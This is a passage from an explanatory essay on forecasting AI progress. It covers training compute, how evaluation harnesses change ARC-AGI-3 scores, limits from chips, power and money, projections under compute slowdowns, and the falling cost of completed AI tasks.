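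OpenAI could presumably have made an even better model by applying the new techniques to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and carefully designed problems, both of which take longer with a large model, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

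GPT-5 took less compute only if we count just the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. The final run is also hard to define. If a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

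Other leading models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period, but some of those runs produced models no better than their competitors.

Developers can't scale up post-training indefinitely without greatly increasing total training compute. When post-training uses a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, tripling it raises the total by only 2%, but once the two are equal, tripling it doubles the total. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, a rate at which it would have caught up with pre-training in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected training runs to start growing again.

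More training compute still seems to help, but we can no longer use it to tell which of two models is better. Wiblin reports a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has about five times as many parameters as its earlier Opus models. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, Mythos brought six months of progress in three months, and progress then returned to its earlier rate. The model's size might be enough to explain the jump, though Wiblin is working from a rumour and two data points.

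### The same model in two harnesses

People can also get better results from a finished model without training it further. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

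ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each position, passes back its moves and controls what it can remember. The first harness, the standard one, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second preserved its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

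TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, about 34 points more than it scored in the standard one at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both harnesses, the second used 49% fewer tokens and ran 3.66 times faster.

Under the rules published in March, the score for each level is the human's number of moves divided by the AI's, squared, with a maximum of 100%. An AI that needs ten times as many moves as the human scores 1%, and one that solves every level but needs 26% more moves scores about 63%. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore doesn't mean that Astra left more than a third of the games unsolved. Astra may have lost some of those points by wasting moves on rediscovering things it had already worked out.

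The choice of harness can change which model looks better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, far above the first score but clearly below the second.

A harness can also contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using a harness that people had built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game using the same harness. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a fair measure of what the system can do, while the 62.7% is more useful for comparing it with models tested in the same way.

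A low score is weak evidence that a trained model can't do something. The memory features required no additional pre-training, and people could have added them to the same weights as soon as they knew how. These features are part of K, the builders' knowledge, and a forecast based only on training compute leaves them out.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Effective compute is supposed to express all such gains as an equivalent increase in scale. But nobody knows how much more training Astra would have needed to score 99.9% in the standard harness, and the answer would probably differ for a test that needed less memory. A single figure for effective compute therefore means little unless we also know which tasks it is based on.

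Redwood Research tries to convert effective compute into something more familiar. Starting from AI about as good as the best human researchers, it suggests that a tenfold increase could buy all of the following at once:

- three times as many copies;
- 1.25 times the speed;
- a twentyfold improvement in rank within a profession, like moving from 2,000th best to 100th.

Redwood Research imagines 20,000 copies of an AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, which together do the work of a million researchers. A millionfold increase in effective compute would turn them into some 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to four billion researchers, or 4,000 times as much work. Each copy would also be far better than any human researcher.

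Rank among humans stops being a natural measure once an AI is better than the best human, so Redwood Research prefers standard deviations, which measure how far somebody is from the average. It estimates a gain of around 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Its evidence includes school and university exams, on which GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute. The gain varied between exams. It was 1.2 on a law school entrance test but only 0.5 on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT. The relationship between human brain size and intelligence suggests a larger gain, of two to six standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

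A millionfold increase in effective compute adds six standard deviations of ability if each factor of ten adds one, and eighteen if each adds three. The difference of twelve is more than the whole range of human ability. Redwood Research calls its post speculative and confusing. Converting compute to ability this way may be good enough for comparing similar models on similar tasks, but not for estimating how much effective compute an AI would need to run a company.

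### How long supply can keep up

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives recent growth rates for the physical side of the forecast.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |

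Training runs can't grow faster than chip sales forever. If a run needed 1% of the year's new computing power today and that share doubled every year, a run would need all of it in less than seven years.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% efficiency, it could repeat that run in about ten days. So for now, companies could train much larger models quickly if they thought it worthwhile, a situation some people call an overhang. But they also need their chips for customers and experiments.

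Money may limit training runs before chip supply does. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 cost around $500 million. If the cost of such a run grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $260 billion in 2030. For comparison, Wiblin puts the whole industry's investment in 2026 at roughly $600 billion. Spending is still rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

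Wiblin expects chips and memory to become the main limit by about 2030. AI companies have grown faster than the chip industry by taking over production that used to serve phones, games and ordinary computers. Once they buy most of what the factories make, they can grow only as fast as total production. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips is rising by just 20% a year, though each new generation of chips also does more.

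Electric power seems more likely to delay growth in computing power than to set a fixed limit on it. The largest data centers use nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and developers can build one in roughly two years. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice the computing power of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Epoch AI thinks the growth in training compute can continue through 2030, so it and Wiblin roughly agree on when that growth is likely to slow.

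Chips also have to run the finished models for users, and FLOP/s is a poor guide to how well they do this, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can read them all in slightly under a millisecond. Many users can share one reading, but the chips must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

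If every recent Nvidia chip of this kind in the world ran Kimi, together they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens in each request. With 128,000 tokens in each request, which is more typical of an AI agent working through a large program, the same chips running the same model could generate 500 million tokens a second, one-fortieth as many.

Memory has recently improved faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who counted only operations would have missed more than a third of the growth in agent capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale.

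### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI. They start from METR's time horizon, Y, and assume that it depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of methods. Methods improve as companies spend compute on experiments, but good ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, the model settles into a simple relationship:

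growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The constant λ measures how strongly progress responds to experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If all three stay fixed, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

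To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the methods are nearly the same. A single γ of about 0.45 fitted both families well, so ten times more compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The largest models did somewhat worse than this fit predicts, and correcting for their balance of size and data removed only part of the shortfall.

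They then used OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. An AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. For week-long tasks at 50% success, the delay is two years, or seven if γ shrinks with scale, as it appears to in the largest models.

The model assumes that progress in methods depends entirely on compute for experiments, which rules out a rapid acceleration driven by automated researchers. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. By a rough calculation, halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

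Events since 2024 are a bigger problem for the assumption that compute and the time horizon have a fixed relationship. According to Wiblin, the time horizon used to double every seven months but has doubled every four since the middle of that year. Meanwhile, growth in the computing power of new AI chips slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Reinforcement learning likely explains the faster doubling, because it got more out of the same compute. Another such change in method could cancel out a slowdown in compute growth, and without one, progress could be slower than the recent trend suggests.

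The faster growth also changes the length of the delay. The next table starts with a horizon of 16 hours in mid-2026, within Wiblin's range of 12 to 24 hours, and halves the growth rate at the start of 2028. A month of work is 167 hours, and a year is 2,000.

| Length of task | Doubling time until 2028 | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 months | August 2027 | August 2027 |
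| One month | 7 months | June 2028 | December 2028 |
| One year | 4 months | October 2028 | August 2029 |
| One year | 7 months | July 2030 | February 2033 |

A slowdown in 2028 does not affect what AI can already do by then, but it greatly delays capabilities that are still several doublings away. This is also why Whitfill and colleagues found longer delays at 80% reliability than at 50%.

### Ord's case for slower progress

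The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027, mainly because of how companies have been using compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and responds to it.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly helps by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. To benefit from it, users must pay for more inference for every question, and unlike training costs, this cost can't be spread over millions of customers. Once companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning cheaply, longer reasoning will be the only way left to improve models, and it will become too expensive.

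He also thinks that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute. His main evidence is a chart of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, but only from 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

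Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks usually need longer reasoning, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve a result. But it doesn't trust Ord's figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and Ord had only a few points to estimate the slope from. In a separate study, at much smaller scales, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI also had little reason to make the training efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

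The most direct evidence against Ord is an analysis by Redwood Research, which found that when AI succeeded at METR's tasks, it cost around 3% as much as a person, and that this percentage did not rise as the tasks got longer. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that longer reasoning might account for more than half of the previous year's progress, and that AI was on its way to costing more than human labour, but he has since changed his mind.

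Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing two reasons a model may use more compute: it thinks longer about the same task, or it does bigger tasks. Bigger tasks also take people longer, so using more compute on them doesn't make AI less competitive. If using an AI costs 3% as much as paying a person for the same task, a company could let it think about 30 times longer before the costs were equal, though the extra thinking might not help much.

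This is one analysis of one set of tasks, nearly all in software. It weakens Ord's argument about cost but doesn't affect his point about reinforcement learning, since such training does become expensive once it takes up half the budget. Through November 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by 14 points a year, with no sign of a slowdown. But Ord's forecast begins in 2027, so these results don't refute it.

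### The price of a finished task

A capability that exists may still be unaffordable, the last of the four senses of "achievable" in the first section. The cost of getting a task done is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

A change in any of the three can outweigh the others. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell by about two thirds, which means that each token had become almost three times as expensive. An index of token prices alone therefore cannot show whether finished work is getting cheaper.

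Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. An older Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it left out reasoning models and was more vulnerable to developers training for the tests. Even the newer, lower estimate may overstate how fast costs fall for real work, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks.

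Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also find, in *The Price of Progress*, that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very fast. They attribute the fall to competition, cheaper hardware and better methods. To separate these causes, they look at open models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can offer them. They also note that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so this year's best result may cost more than last year's did when it was new, even though last year's result is now cheaper to match.

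At the frontier, a solution can cost far more than a single attempt. In a hypothetical example, if a laboratory spends $300 on each of 100 open mathematics problems and its AI solves two, each solution costs $15,000, or fifty times the price of an attempt. If costs fall five- to tenfold in a year, equally hard problems would then cost $1,500 to $3,000 each. But the two solved problems were presumably among the easier ones, so the remaining problems would probably cost more than that.

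$15,000 is a lot for a mathematician without a grant but very little for a company that needs the answer. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a manager may need days to find out that a market analysis is wrong. Cheaper tokens don't help if no attempt succeeds. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including the two that lead its index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

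Prices also depend on demand for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. If that continues, it expects the best models to become more expensive and most users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly. A smooth price trend like Cotra's works for one buyer in a large market, but less well when several companies, each planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, are bidding for the output of the same few factories.
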